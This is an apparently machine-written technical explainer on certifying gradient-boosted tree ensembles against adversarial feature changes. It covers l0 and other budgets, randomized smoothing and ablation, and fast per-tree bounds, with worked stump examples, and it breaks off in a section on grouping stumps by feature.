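# Certifying Gradient-Boosted Trees and Other Tree Models Against Adversarial Feature Changes

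## What it means to certify a tree model against changed features

Gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDTs) are machine-learning models that add up the scores of many decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. They work on tables where each row is a case, such as a loan application or a card payment, and each column is a feature, a fact about that case. Some people gain from a wrong prediction about their case and can change some of its features. A certificate is a proof that no such change within a stated limit will alter the prediction for a given row.

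GBDTs remain a common production choice for fraud detection, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found that tabular foundation models (large pretrained networks that read the training table at prediction time) matched or beat older methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional deep learning did better on larger tables, and on tasks where the test rows come from a hospital or customer absent from the training data. Trees are also faster. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) puts the time limit for a fraud scorer at 2 milliseconds. The fastest foundation model it measured took 151 milliseconds on a GPU, while CatBoost, a GBDT library, took 1.2 milliseconds on a single CPU core.

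### How boosted trees predict

A decision tree is a nested series of threshold tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number and sends the row left if the feature is at or below that number, and right otherwise. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a score. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, gives an example tree whose first test is x1 ≤ 10. Rows that pass are then tested on x2 ≤ 5, scoring 0.2 if they pass and 0.8 if they fail. Rows that fail the first test are tested on x2 ≤ 8, scoring 0.3 if they pass and 0.6 if they fail. The row (8, 6) therefore scores 0.8, and the row (12, 7) scores 0.3.

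Any other row with x1 above 10 and x2 at or below 8 also scores 0.3. The set of all such rows is the leaf box, which has one interval per feature, unbounded for any feature the path never tests. A tree's boxes cover all possible inputs without overlapping. The score is constant within each box and jumps at the edge.

Boosting builds the ensemble one tree at a time, fitting each new tree to the error left by the sum of the earlier ones. The chapter *Ensembles* in the manual for scikit-learn, a Python library, recommends boosted trees for tabular data in particular. For a two-class problem, the model adds the leaf scores and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Many libraries first convert the total into a probability, but the conversion is increasing, so a cutoff on the probability is equivalent to a cutoff on the total, and a certificate can use the total alone.

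The running example is a small ensemble with two features and three trees. Each tree is a decision stump, meaning it has a single split.

| Tree | Test | Score if the test holds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 ≤ 5 | +2 | −1 |
| B | x1 ≤ 3 | −2 | +1 |
| C | x2 ≤ 6 | +1 | −1 |

The input is x1 = 4, x2 = 2. Tree A gives +2, tree B gives +1 and tree C gives +1. The score is 4 and the class is positive.

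### Surviving an attack and holding a certificate

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time to try to cause a wrong prediction. It leaves the trained model unchanged, unlike attacks that also alter the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists 2004 work on spam filters among the early published cases and financial applications among the later targets.

Small feature changes can fool a tree model, even though its score moves in jumps and gives an attacker no slope to follow. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, attacked 200-tree models that classified small images of digits and clothing. Their attack, which needs only the predicted class, found alterations that flipped the class but looked like imperceptible noise to a person. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble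 Classifiers*, had already found that tree ensembles were as accurate on a digit task as logistic regression, a support vector machine and neural networks, but were consistently the easiest to fool.

Gradient attacks do fail without a slope, because they repeatedly move the input in the direction that changes the score fastest. Around the example input, a small change to either feature leaves the score at 4. The gradient is therefore zero and the attack never moves, so the input appears robust even though x1 = 3 and x2 = 7 would flip the class. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues record gradient attacks on XGBoost, another GBDT library, as having no effect, and judge its robustness mainly from attacks that query the model.

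Even when an attack can move away from the original input, its result depends on how the evaluator searches. On loan records from Lending Club, Zeng and colleagues first ran a gradient attack without constraints, then discarded altered records that broke the rules of the data, such as the formula linking the instalment to the loan. This left an average of 3.7 records that changed the predicted class. When they enforced the rules during the search and confined the attack to fields a borrower can influence, the average rose to 2,832.3 with the same model and budget. NIST describes a similar pattern across the field, where researchers kept publishing defences tested against weak attacks and stronger attacks then broke them. Carlini and Wagner got past 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences.

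The difference between the two sorts of evidence can be stated exactly in terms of r*, the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call the minimal adversarial perturbation in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. An attack that succeeds with a change of size d shows that r* is at most d, but a failed attack shows nothing about r*. Verification computes r* or a lower bound on it, so no attack using a smaller change can succeed, even one that hasn't been invented yet. The faster attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) tightens the upper bound on r*, which helps expose weak models but cannot certify a strong one.

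A model's certified prediction for a row can be wrong and stay wrong under every change in the budget.

### Budgets and radii

The size of a change depends on the distance that measures it, and the choice of distance fixes what the attacker may do. With x for the original input and x′ for the altered one, the usual budgets are these:

| Distance | Formula | What a budget of k allows |
|---|---|---|
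| ℓ0 | number of features i with xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ | any values at all in up to k features of the attacker's choice |
| ℓ2 | √ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² | changes to any features, up to a straight-line distance of k |
| ℓ∞ | largest \|xᵢ − x′ᵢ\| | a change of up to k in every feature at once |

According to Kantchelian and colleagues, minimising the ℓ0 norm typically produces a few changes of arbitrary size, minimising ℓ2 produces smaller changes over more features, and minimising ℓ∞ produces the smallest possible changes, spread evenly over the input. An attack under an ℓ0 budget is a feature-level attack.

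The certified radius of an input is the largest budget for which the certificate holds. For ℓ0, it is a whole number of features. If the verification is exact, it is one less than the number of features the smallest successful attack changes.

In the running example the ℓ0 radius takes a few lines of arithmetic. There are infinitely many altered inputs, but the score depends only on which leaf each tree reaches. The thresholds 3 and 5 cut x1 into three ranges, and the threshold 6 cuts x2 into two, which leaves six boxes to check:

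| | x1 ≤ 3 | 3 < x1 ≤ 5 | x1 > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 ≤ 6 | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 |
| x2 > 6 | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 |

The input sits in the middle of the top row. Changing only x1 keeps it in that row, where the lowest score is 1, and changing only x2 keeps it in the middle column, where the lowest score is 2. The class therefore stays positive after a change to any one feature. Changing both features can move the input to a bottom corner, where the score is −1 and the class flips, so the ℓ0 radius is 1.

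The top row holds up because trees A and B both test x1. Tree A gives its low score only when x1 is above 5, and tree B only when x1 is at or below 3, so no value of x1 produces both low scores.

The same boxes give the other radii. The nearest change that flips the prediction lowers x1 by 1, to 3, and raises x2 by slightly more than 4, past 6. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore 4, and the ℓ2 radius is √(1² + 4²), about 4.12. None of these certificates replaces another, because each covers different changes. Setting x1 to a million changes only one feature, so it is within an ℓ0 budget of 1 but far outside an ℓ2 budget of 4.12. Moving both features by 0.1 is within that ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ0 budget.

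### Why count changed features in a table

In an image, every feature is a brightness on the same scale, so a straight-line distance between two images has some meaning. A credit table might hold age in years, income in dollars and type of employment. The ℓ2 distance adds up the squared differences in all of these, so it depends on how each feature is recorded. Suppose x2 in the example is a water level in metres. If the operator records it in centimetres, the input becomes 200 and the threshold 600. The model's predictions stay the same, but the ℓ2 radius rises from 4.12 to about 400. In kilometres it drops to about 1. The ℓ0 radius is 1 in all three cases.

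The predictions stay the same after the conversion because a tree uses only the order of the values in each column. One proof in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (2022) therefore replaces the whole training sample with one ordering per feature. *Ranking Perspective for Tree-based Methods with Applications to Symbolic Feature Selection* (2024) concludes that changing units, even with a different multiplier for each column, does not change the choice of splits.

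The invariance is exact for a trained model if the thresholds are transformed along with the column. But Galili and Meilijson (2016) point out in *Splitting matters* that retraining on a transformed column can shift predictions near a split, because many programs place the threshold halfway between two training values. If those values are 2 and 10, the threshold is 6. If the analyst squares the column first, the threshold is halfway between 4 and 100, at 52. That corresponds to about 7.2 on the original scale, so a new row with the value 7 falls on the other side of the split. A change of units scales the threshold in proportion and does not have this effect.

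Standardising the columns, so that each has the same spread, removes the dependence on units. But it also treats a change of one standard deviation in income as equal to a change of one standard deviation in age, and nothing about the attacker's situation suggests that the two are equally hard to make. Categories are often encoded as a block of zeros with a single one, and *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that a switch from [0,1,0] to [1,0,0] then produces a large, fixed ℓ2 distance, however trivial the switch is in practice. The ℓ∞ distance works even less well on yes/no columns, where every possible attack has size 1. Counting changed features avoids both problems, provided that the analyst counts the original column as one feature and not each of its encoded parts.

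*Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) recommends the ℓ0 budget for tables with mixed types and scales. The budget also fits the attacker in the paper's example of a sensor network, where each sensor supplies one feature. Someone who takes over a sensor can report any reading, so a limit on the size of the change would be arbitrary, but an engineer can reason about how many sensors might be compromised. If x1 and x2 come from two sensors, the radius of 1 means that an attacker who controls only one of them cannot flip the class with any reading, while an attacker who controls both can. The operator does not need to know which sensor is compromised for this guarantee to hold.

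The ℓ0 budget is harsh because a changed feature may take any value, including values that a simple range check would reject. A model that relies heavily on a single column may therefore have a radius of 0 on most rows. The budget also treats all columns as equally easy to change. Zeng and colleagues stress that fraudsters can influence the fields they fill in themselves but cannot freely rewrite a credit bureau's records. Kantchelian and colleagues allow for such differences by weighting changes to each feature separately. When the concern is a slight error in every reading at once, ℓ∞ is the better description.

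### Bounds, exact answers and test-set scores

Checking every box works for three stumps, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Many of these are impossible, as with the low leaves of trees A and B, but the general problem is still NP-complete. Chen and colleagues pose it as a yes-or-no question of whether any input within the budget gets a different class. Exact verification always answers this question correctly if it finishes. For budgets such as ℓ∞, repeating the question with larger and smaller budgets narrows the range that contains the radius.

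A sound bound is a quick worst-case estimate. It never certifies an unsafe input but may fail to certify a safe one, so it returns either "safe" or "unknown". An exact search that runs out of time also returns "unknown". An input with an "unknown" result is not certified, even if it is safe.

Two measures summarize these answers over a whole test set. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at that budget. Median certified robustness is the median certified radius, with misclassified inputs counted as minus infinity. Hammoudeh and Lowd follow this convention so that a wrong prediction doesn't raise the median just because it is stable. For example, if one of five test inputs is misclassified and the others have ℓ0 radii of 0, 1, 2 and 3, certified accuracy is 80% at budget 0, where it equals ordinary accuracy,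 then 60% at budget 1, 40% at 2 and 20% at 3. Median certified robustness is 1.

Both figures depend on the verifier as well as the model. If a loose bound certifies only budget 0 for the input whose true radius is 1, the median falls to 0 even though the model is unchanged. A low score may therefore be due to a fragile model or a loose bound, and running a good attack on the uncertified rows helps to tell which.

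A high score can also mislead, especially on fraud data. One of the card-payment datasets in *FraudBench* has 284,807 transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. A model that labelled every payment legitimate would give the same output under any attack, so its certified accuracy on that dataset would be 99.83% at every budget, but it would catch no fraud. Since fraudsters try to make fraudulent payments pass as legitimate, the relevant figure is certified accuracy on the fraudulent rows alone.

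## Why smoothing and ablation certificates were built around neural networks

Exact verification and sound bounds rely on the structure of the original model, while randomized smoothing builds a new model from it. The original, called the base model, classifies many randomly altered copies of the input, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. The certificate covers this vote and follows from the vote shares alone, so it doesn't require analysing the base model's internals.

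Researchers developed the approach for neural networks because the alternatives did not work on large ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Faster, more conservative methods had not worked on networks able to classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and smoothing was the only certified method that had.

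### Voting over noisy copies

The Gaussian version of smoothing adds random noise to every feature of every copy. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that the base model assigns to the winning class. For a two-class problem, Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote keeps its winner under every change whose ℓ2 size is below

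R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A share of 0.5 gives a radius of zero, 0.9 gives 1.28σ and 0.99 gives 2.33σ. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

An attack shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount as the input. The proof uses the worst-case base model among those that give the winning class a share of p around the original input. The winning class loses the most votes when the base model has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with the winning class on the side the copies move away from. After a shift of size s, the winning class still has a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base model with the same p keeps at least this share. Since the worst-case model also fits the observed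 p, no method that uses only p can certify a larger radius.

The running example is small enough to work out by hand, using σ = 1 and the usual input, x1 = 4 and x2 = 2. The ensemble's score is negative only in the two bottom corners of the grid, where x2 is above 6 and x1 is outside the middle column. Noise moves x2 above 6 with probability 0.0000317 and x1 out of the middle column with probability 0.317, so about one noisy copy in 100,000 gets a negative score. The share p is therefore 0.99999, and the certified radius is 4.26.

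This radius is larger than the ensemble's own ℓ2 radius of 4.12 because the certificate applies to the vote, not to the ensemble itself. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 6.01, a distance of 4.13 from the input, the ensemble's score is −1. But about 74% of the noisy copies around that point still have a positive score, so the vote stays positive. An operator who certifies the vote but deploys the original ensemble gets no guarantee from the certificate.

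More noise allows larger radii but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, and the smoothed network classified 67% correctly without an attack. To certify a radius of 3, they needed σ = 1. They certified 12% of photographs at that radius, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

### What sampling costs

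A neural network is too complicated to compute p exactly, so the method estimates it. It uses a first batch of noisy copies to identify the leading class and a second, larger batch to calculate a lower confidence limit for that class's share. This limit replaces p in the formula. If it is at or below one half, the method abstains, which lowers certified accuracy just as an error does. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, used 1,000 copies for the first batch and 10,000 for the second, and report that a competing study by Lee and colleagues used 100 and 100,000.

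Each input's sampled certificate has a small chance α of being false. With α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 rows could contain around ten false certificates.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius, even for a base model that never wavers. Suppose all n copies in the second batch vote the same way. A class with true share p would produce that result with probability pⁿ, so the sample cannot rule out any share above α^(1/n). This value becomes the lower limit. With α = 0.001, the largest radii that sampling can certify are these:

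| Copies in the second batch | Lower limit if all agree | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

In the running example, 100,000 copies can therefore certify a radius of at most 3.81, although the true share supports 4.26. Using ten times as many copies would raise this limit by only about half of σ. A larger σ raises the limit in proportion but reduces accuracy.

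The copies also take time to score. Hammoudeh and Lowd timed a related method, randomized ablation, with up to 100,000 copies per certificate. One certificate took 0.31 seconds on tabular data with a linear base model, and 5.4 seconds on small colour photographs with a neural network. An operator can compute certificates offline, but each prediction is also a vote over copies, and Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies per prediction. At the 1.2 milliseconds that Tanna and colleagues measured for a CatBoost prediction, 10,000 separate calls would take 12 seconds. Scoring the copies in batches would be faster, but a fraud scorer has a time limit of 2 milliseconds. For some tree models, the vote share can be computed exactly, which removes both the sampling and the ceiling.

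### Hiding features instead of adding noise

A Gaussian certificate is of little use against a feature-level attack, because changing one feature can move the input any distance. In images, a pixel's brightness has a fixed range, so a limit on the number of changed pixels also limits the ℓ2 distance. An ℓ2 certificate can therefore be converted into an ℓ0 certificate, which covers a given number of changed pixels, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker than that of a certificate designed for ℓ0. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two when an attacker changes five pixels of an ImageNet photograph. The converted certificate guaranteed that the right class stayed among the top three for 9.0% of photographs, while the one designed for ℓ0 did so for 69.2%. The conversion gives no guarantee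 for a column such as income, which has no upper limit.

The ℓ0 certificate comes from Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation. The method makes copies of the input, each of which keeps e of the d features, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a marker. The base model classifies the copies, and the most common class becomes the prediction.

The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose the attacker changes ρ features. A copy that hides all of them is identical before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. There are C(d, e) ways to choose the kept features, and C(d−ρ, e) of these avoid every changed feature. The attack can therefore affect at most this share of the copies:

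Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, e) / C(d, e)

No class's share can change by more than Δ, so a class with a share above 1/2 + Δ keeps its majority whichever features and values the attacker chooses.

Hammoudeh and Lowd applied ablation to Weather, a table with 128 features used to predict ground temperature to within 3°C. Since the output is a number, the smoothed model takes the median of the copies' predictions. That median can then be checked against each end of the permitted range by a two-way vote. At the upper end, for example, each copy's prediction counts as a vote for below or above the limit.

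Take 45 kept features. If one feature changes, the attack affects 45/128 of the copies, or 0.352, so the winning side needs a share above 0.852. If two features change, Δ is 0.581 and the required share is above 1. No base model can reach that, however accurate it is. The table shows how the requirement changes with the number of kept features, alongside the results that Hammoudeh and Lowd obtained with a linear base model:

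| Features kept | Share needed for 1 change | For 2 changes | For 3 changes | Most changes any base model could survive | Accuracy | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.852 | impossible | impossible | 1 | 75.2% | 1 |
| 25 | 0.695 | 0.854 | 0.982 | 3 | 68.7% | 1 |
| 12 | 0.594 | 0.679 | 0.758 | 6 | 57.7% | 1 |

Hiding more features lowers the required share, but it also leaves the base model with less information. On Weather, the median did not exceed 1 at any setting. In the running example, with two features and one kept, a single change affects half of the copies, so the required share is above 1. Ablation therefore cannot certify any change to the smoothed ensemble, even though the original ensemble has an exact ℓ0 radius of 1.

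For problems with many classes, Levine and Feizi also give a rule that requires the winner's vote share to exceed the runner-up's by more than 2Δ. Jia and colleagues refine this rule. A vote share can only be a whole number of copies divided by C(d, e), so they round the winner's lower limit up to the next possible value and the runner-up's upper limit down. They prove that certifying a larger radius would require assumptions about the base model. They also extend the certificate to the top k classes, where their radius is within one feature of the best possible.

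The rounding matters only when there are few possible copies. Keeping 45 of 128 features allows more than 10³⁴ copies, so the original and refined rules are practically the same in a two-way vote. But Hammoudeh and Lowd report a median of 1 for the refined version on Weather at every setting they tried from 12 to 45 kept features, and a median of 0 for the original. The published formulas do not account for this difference, so it probably comes from how the two versions were run.

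### What the theorems require of the base model

Neither the smoothing proof nor the ablation proof uses any property of neural networks. Cohen and colleagues chose to assume nothing about the base model in their smoothing theorem because nobody knew which convenient assumptions modern networks satisfied. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines a smoothing guarantee as one that holds for every function whose output is 0 or 1. Jia and colleagues describe ablation as applicable to any classifier.

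Smoothing therefore applies to a tree ensemble without modification. The jumps in the ensemble's output defeat gradient attacks, but smoothing still works because the noise averages them out. As an input moves across a threshold, the share of noisy copies on each side changes gradually. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any base function.

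The same freedom extends to preprocessing. Noise can turn a count of three packets into 3.7 or −1, and a pipeline may clip or round such values before the model receives them. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) treats the clipping step and the model as a single function, so the theorem applies to the combination unchanged.

### How neural networks shaped the practice

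A valid certificate can have a radius of zero. For the certificate to be useful, the base model must classify altered copies of an input consistently, and a model trained only on clean data often does not. The usual remedy is to train on altered copies too, which suits neural networks particularly well.

Gradient descent trains a network in many small steps, each on a small batch of examples, so the program can draw new noise or hide different features at every step without storing the altered examples. Levine and Feizi choose new pixels to hide for each batch and, for speed, hide the same ones in every image of the batch. The network almost never receives the same partial image twice, but it can still memorize the training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a network given 125 of each image's 1,024 pixels correctly classified 99.9% of partial training images but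 only 80.5% of partial test images.

Decision-tree algorithms instead compare possible thresholds at each node, using all the rows that reach it, and keep the best one. They need the full table before training starts, so the noise has to be added beforehand as extra rows. Li trained language models to detect network attacks this way, adding two noisy copies of each training row, or four where two were too few. The same enlarged table could be used to train a tree ensemble with no change to the algorithm.

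Storing several noisy versions of each row takes more memory. Weather has about 3 million training rows, so ten versions of each would produce 30 million rows and 3.9 billion values. At four bytes per value, this takes about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped desktop computer. Because boosting adds trees one at a time, a program could instead draw a new noisy table before each tree, but it would have to rescore the new rows with all the earlier trees. This is compatible with boosting but takes extra code and computing time.

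#### Representing a hidden feature

Ablation also needs a way to represent a hidden feature. Zero cannot mark a hidden pixel because it already means black. Levine and Feizi therefore use two numbers per pixel, encoding a visible pixel of brightness s as (s, 1 − s) and a hidden one as (0, 0). A network can easily take the extra input channels, but the encoding would also work for a tree. The two numbers for a visible pixel add up to 1, so they cannot both be below one half, and a tree can recognise a hidden pixel by testing each number against that threshold.

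The encoding of hidden pixels mattered little. When Levine and Feizi replaced them with the average brightness instead, accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from 96.7% to 96.3%, and the median certificate fell from 8 pixels to 7. On CIFAR-10 the median stayed at 7. Random values are a worse substitute, because the model cannot distinguish them from genuine ones. Lee and colleagues used random values, and their median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels.

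In a table, an even simpler way to hide a feature is to delete its value. This works in XGBoost and LightGBM, the two GBDT libraries most relevant here, because they accept missing values and set during training which branch a row takes when the tested feature is missing.

#### Why images suit ablation

The early experiments with ablation used only images, which suit the method regardless of the base model. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can classify an image from very few of them. Keeping few pixels also makes Δ small, because when one feature changes, Δ is e/d, the fraction of features that each copy keeps. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels and still reached 96.7% accuracy, while one changed pixel affected under 6% of the copies. On ImageNet, they kept 2% of the pixels and obtained a median certificate of 16 pixels.

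A table usually has fewer columns than an image has pixels, and its columns repeat less of each other's information. Keeping 45 features on Weather keeps 35% of the row, so a single change affects six times as many copies as on MNIST. If each copy kept ten columns of a 30-column table, certifying one change would require a share above 0.833, and certifying two would be impossible. These figures depend only on d, e and ρ, so they are the same for a tree ensemble as for a network.

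#### Tools that follow layers

Much of the other software for certifying models depends directly on the structure of a neural network. Cohen and colleagues describe a family of methods that go through a network one layer at a time and track all the values an attack could produce at each layer. Interval bound propagation tracks a lowest and highest value for each unit. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes 2a − b must lie between −1 and 2. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the range becomes 0 to 2. CROWN, a related method, uses sloping linear bounds instead of constant ones and often gets tighter results.

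These programs are written for weighted sums and activation functions, which trees don't have. They therefore depend on neural networks, whereas smoothing is tied to them only by habit. The underlying idea still applies to trees, because a range for each feature determines which leaves a row can reach.

### Whether ablation rules out trees

Hammoudeh and Lowd state that ablation "generally prevents the use of tree-based models". In the longer version of the paper, they explain that hiding a feature amounts to marking it as missing, so the base model must remain accurate when much of its input is missing. In their view, ablation works best with parametric models trained by gradient methods and "cannot be directly combined" with GBDTs.

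This claim is wrong about the theorem, because the counting argument holds for any function that accepts a row with hidden features, including a GBDT that handles missing values. But it is plausible about accuracy, because a model can accept missing values and still predict poorly when features are hidden.

In the running example, suppose a copy keeps x2 = 2 and hides x1. Trees A and B each need a rule for a missing x1, but if the training table had no missing values, the data doesn't determine that rule. Both trees might send the row to their low leaves, a combination that no actual value of x1 can produce. The score would then be −1 − 2 + 1 = −2, and the copy would vote for the wrong class even though nobody has attacked either feature. Certificates based on such votes would still be valid, but the method would rarely produce one.

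Hiding features disrupts deeper trees more. If a path in a Weather model tests five different features and each copy keeps 45 of the 128 features, all five are visible in fewer than one copy in 200. In nearly every copy, the row's route depends at least partly on the rules for missing values. Training on rows with hidden features would base those rules on data, and might also lead the algorithm to spread its splits over more features. This training requires a larger stored table, as adding noise does, and may reduce accuracy. An experiment could measure both of these practical obstacles.

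The answer matters because the choice of base model can affect accuracy a good deal. When Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a single model on all of Weather's features, LightGBM was within 3°C on 92.7% of test rows and a linear model on 86.1%. On Ames, a much smaller table of house prices, the linear model was slightly ahead, at 89.3% against 88.1%. Because they used linear base models for ablation on both tables, we can't tell from their results how well ablation would perform with boosted trees, or how it would then compare with FPA, the feature-splitting method they propose.

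### Smoothing XGBoost and LightGBM

Li's study directly tests Gaussian smoothing on boosted trees. It uses three network traffic datasets, where the model labels each connection as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. An attacker can set some features, such as the size of the packets sent, but cannot control others, such as how many bytes the remote machine returns. Li smoothed the trees in two ways, adding noise either to the controllable features alone or to all features. When only the controllable features receive noise, the certificate covers changes to those features only.

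The trees themselves had been trained on clean data. With σ = 0.25, their certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 ranged from 3% to 87%:

| Traffic data | XGBoost, noise on controllable features | XGBoost, noise on all features | LightGBM, noise on controllable features | LightGBM, noise on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 53% | 73% | 37% | 17% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 67% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
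| RT-IoT2022 | 74% | 3% | 67% | 18% |

Li interprets these results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Li first describes tree ensembles as unstable under any input noise and attributes the low scores to abstention, but later treats the higher scores as evidence that trees tolerate noise better than language models do. The study gives abstention rates for the language models but not for the trees, so a low score could mean either that the votes were too evenly split or that the trees voted firmly for the wrong class.

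The scale of the noise probably explains at least some of the failures. Li rescales counts so that neighbouring whole numbers are at most 0.0001 apart, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves a count by thousands of steps. A tree that separates normal traffic from an attack at "three packets or fewer" loses that distinction in almost every noisy copy. This has more chances to happen when noise is added to all 83 features of RT-IoT2022 rather than only the 27 controllable ones. The scale of the noise does not explain why XGBoost did 20 points better on CIC-IDS-2018 with noise on more features, and that gap is too large to be explained by the choice of 160 test rows.

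Li also used few copies, drawing only 200 for each confidence limit because language models are slow to run, and kept the same setting for the trees. With α = 0.001, at least 123 of the 200 votes (62%) must agree to avoid an abstention, and about 138 (69%) to certify a radius of 0.05. With 100,000 copies, the required shares would fall to about 50.5% and 58%, and boosted trees are fast enough to make that practical. When Li increased the number of copies from 200 to 1,000 for the noise-trained language models, certified accuracy rose by only 1.2 points on average and 4.1 at most. But most of those models, unlike the trees, had already learned to classify noisy copies consistently.

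Even the best score covers only a weak attack. On CIC-IDS-2018 an attacker controls 14 features, and shifting each by 0.05 moves the input an ℓ2 distance of 0.187, well outside the certified radius.

The most important missing experiment is training the trees on noisy data. For language models on the first two datasets, Li found that noise training raised certified accuracy from 14–57% to 68–100%. The trees reached 37–80% without noise training, with noise on the same controllable features. On each of these datasets, both tree models did better than both language models trained on clean data. Training the trees on the same enlarged tables would show whether they improve as much, and would require no new theory or GPU.

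## Computing a fast bound, and the exact answer for one-split trees

The fastest way to certify a trained tree ensemble uses only its thresholds and leaf scores. It needs no noisy copies or votes, and the certificate applies to the deployed ensemble itself. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) finds the worst score an attack within the budget can cause in each tree separately, then adds these scores. If the total has the same sign as the original prediction, no attack within the budget can change the class. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) derives a similar bound on an ensemble's output.

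### Adding up the worst leaves

To find a tree's worst score under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the program walks down from the root. At a test xⱼ ≤ b, it follows the left branch if xⱼ − ε is at or below b, and the right branch if xⱼ + ε is above b. It often follows both. For a positive prediction, the worst score is the lowest among the leaves it reaches.

For other budgets, the program measures the distance from the row to each leaf box by moving each feature the shortest distance into its interval. In the example tree from Calzavara and colleagues, the row (12, 7) scores 0.3. The only lower leaf, worth 0.2, requires x1 at or below 10 and x2 at or below 5, so both features must fall by 2. An ℓ∞ budget of 2 allows this. An ℓ2 budget of 2 does not, because the distance is √8, about 2.83. An ℓ0 budget of 1 does not either, because it lets only one feature change. The tree's worst score is therefore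 0.2 under the ℓ∞ budget and 0.3 under the other two.

The proof that the sum is a sound bound takes two lines. Let mₜ be the lowest score that tree t can give within the budget, and let x′ be any altered input within it:

fₜ(x′) ≥ mₜ for every tree t, so

F(x′) = Σ fₜ(x′) ≥ Σ mₜ

If Σ mₜ is above zero, so is the score of every allowed x′. For a negative prediction, the program adds up each tree's highest reachable score and checks that the total is negative. With more than two classes, it compares the predicted class with each other class, treating the predicted class's trees minus the other class's trees as one ensemble.

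Under ℓ∞, the program visits each leaf at most once, so a hundred trees with eight leaves each need at most 800 checks.

### When trees share a feature

In the running example, an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5 lets x1 range from 2.5 to 5.5 and x2 from 0.5 to 3.5. The worst reachable scores are −1 for tree A, −2 for tree B and +1 for tree C, so the bound is −1 − 2 + 1 = −2 and the result is "unknown". The true minimum is 1, because no value of x1 gives both A and B their worst scores.

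Because of this error, the bound certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 1, when the true radius is 4. At a budget of exactly 1, x1 can reach 3 but cannot pass 5, and the bound is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. At any larger budget, both low leaves are within reach and the bound drops to −2.

More trees can widen the gap without limit. If the ensemble had 100 copies of tree A, 100 of tree B and one of tree C, the true minimum at a budget of 1.5 would still be 1, because each A–B pair contributes at least 0, but the bound would be −299. The same sum appears in *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026), which studies recourse, the question of what changes within a budget would reverse a rejection. *CERBO* calls the sum loose because a single set of changes can rarely reach the worst leaves of different trees.

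Under ℓ∞ the sum is exact if an attacker cannot exploit the same feature in two trees at once. Calzavara and colleagues train their ensembles to have this property. An ordinary model lacks it, but if all its trees are stumps, a small change to the calculation gives the exact answer.

### Grouping stumps by feature

A stump reads only one feature, so all the stumps that read the same feature can be added together before looking for the worst case. In the running example, trees A and B combine into one function of x1, and tree C is a function of x2:

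| | Low range | Middle range | High range |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁(x1) = A + B | 0 if x1 ≤ 3 | 3 if 3 < x1 ≤ 5 | 0 if x1 > 5 |
| g₂(x2) = C | 1 if x2 ≤ 6 | – | −1 if x2 > 6 |

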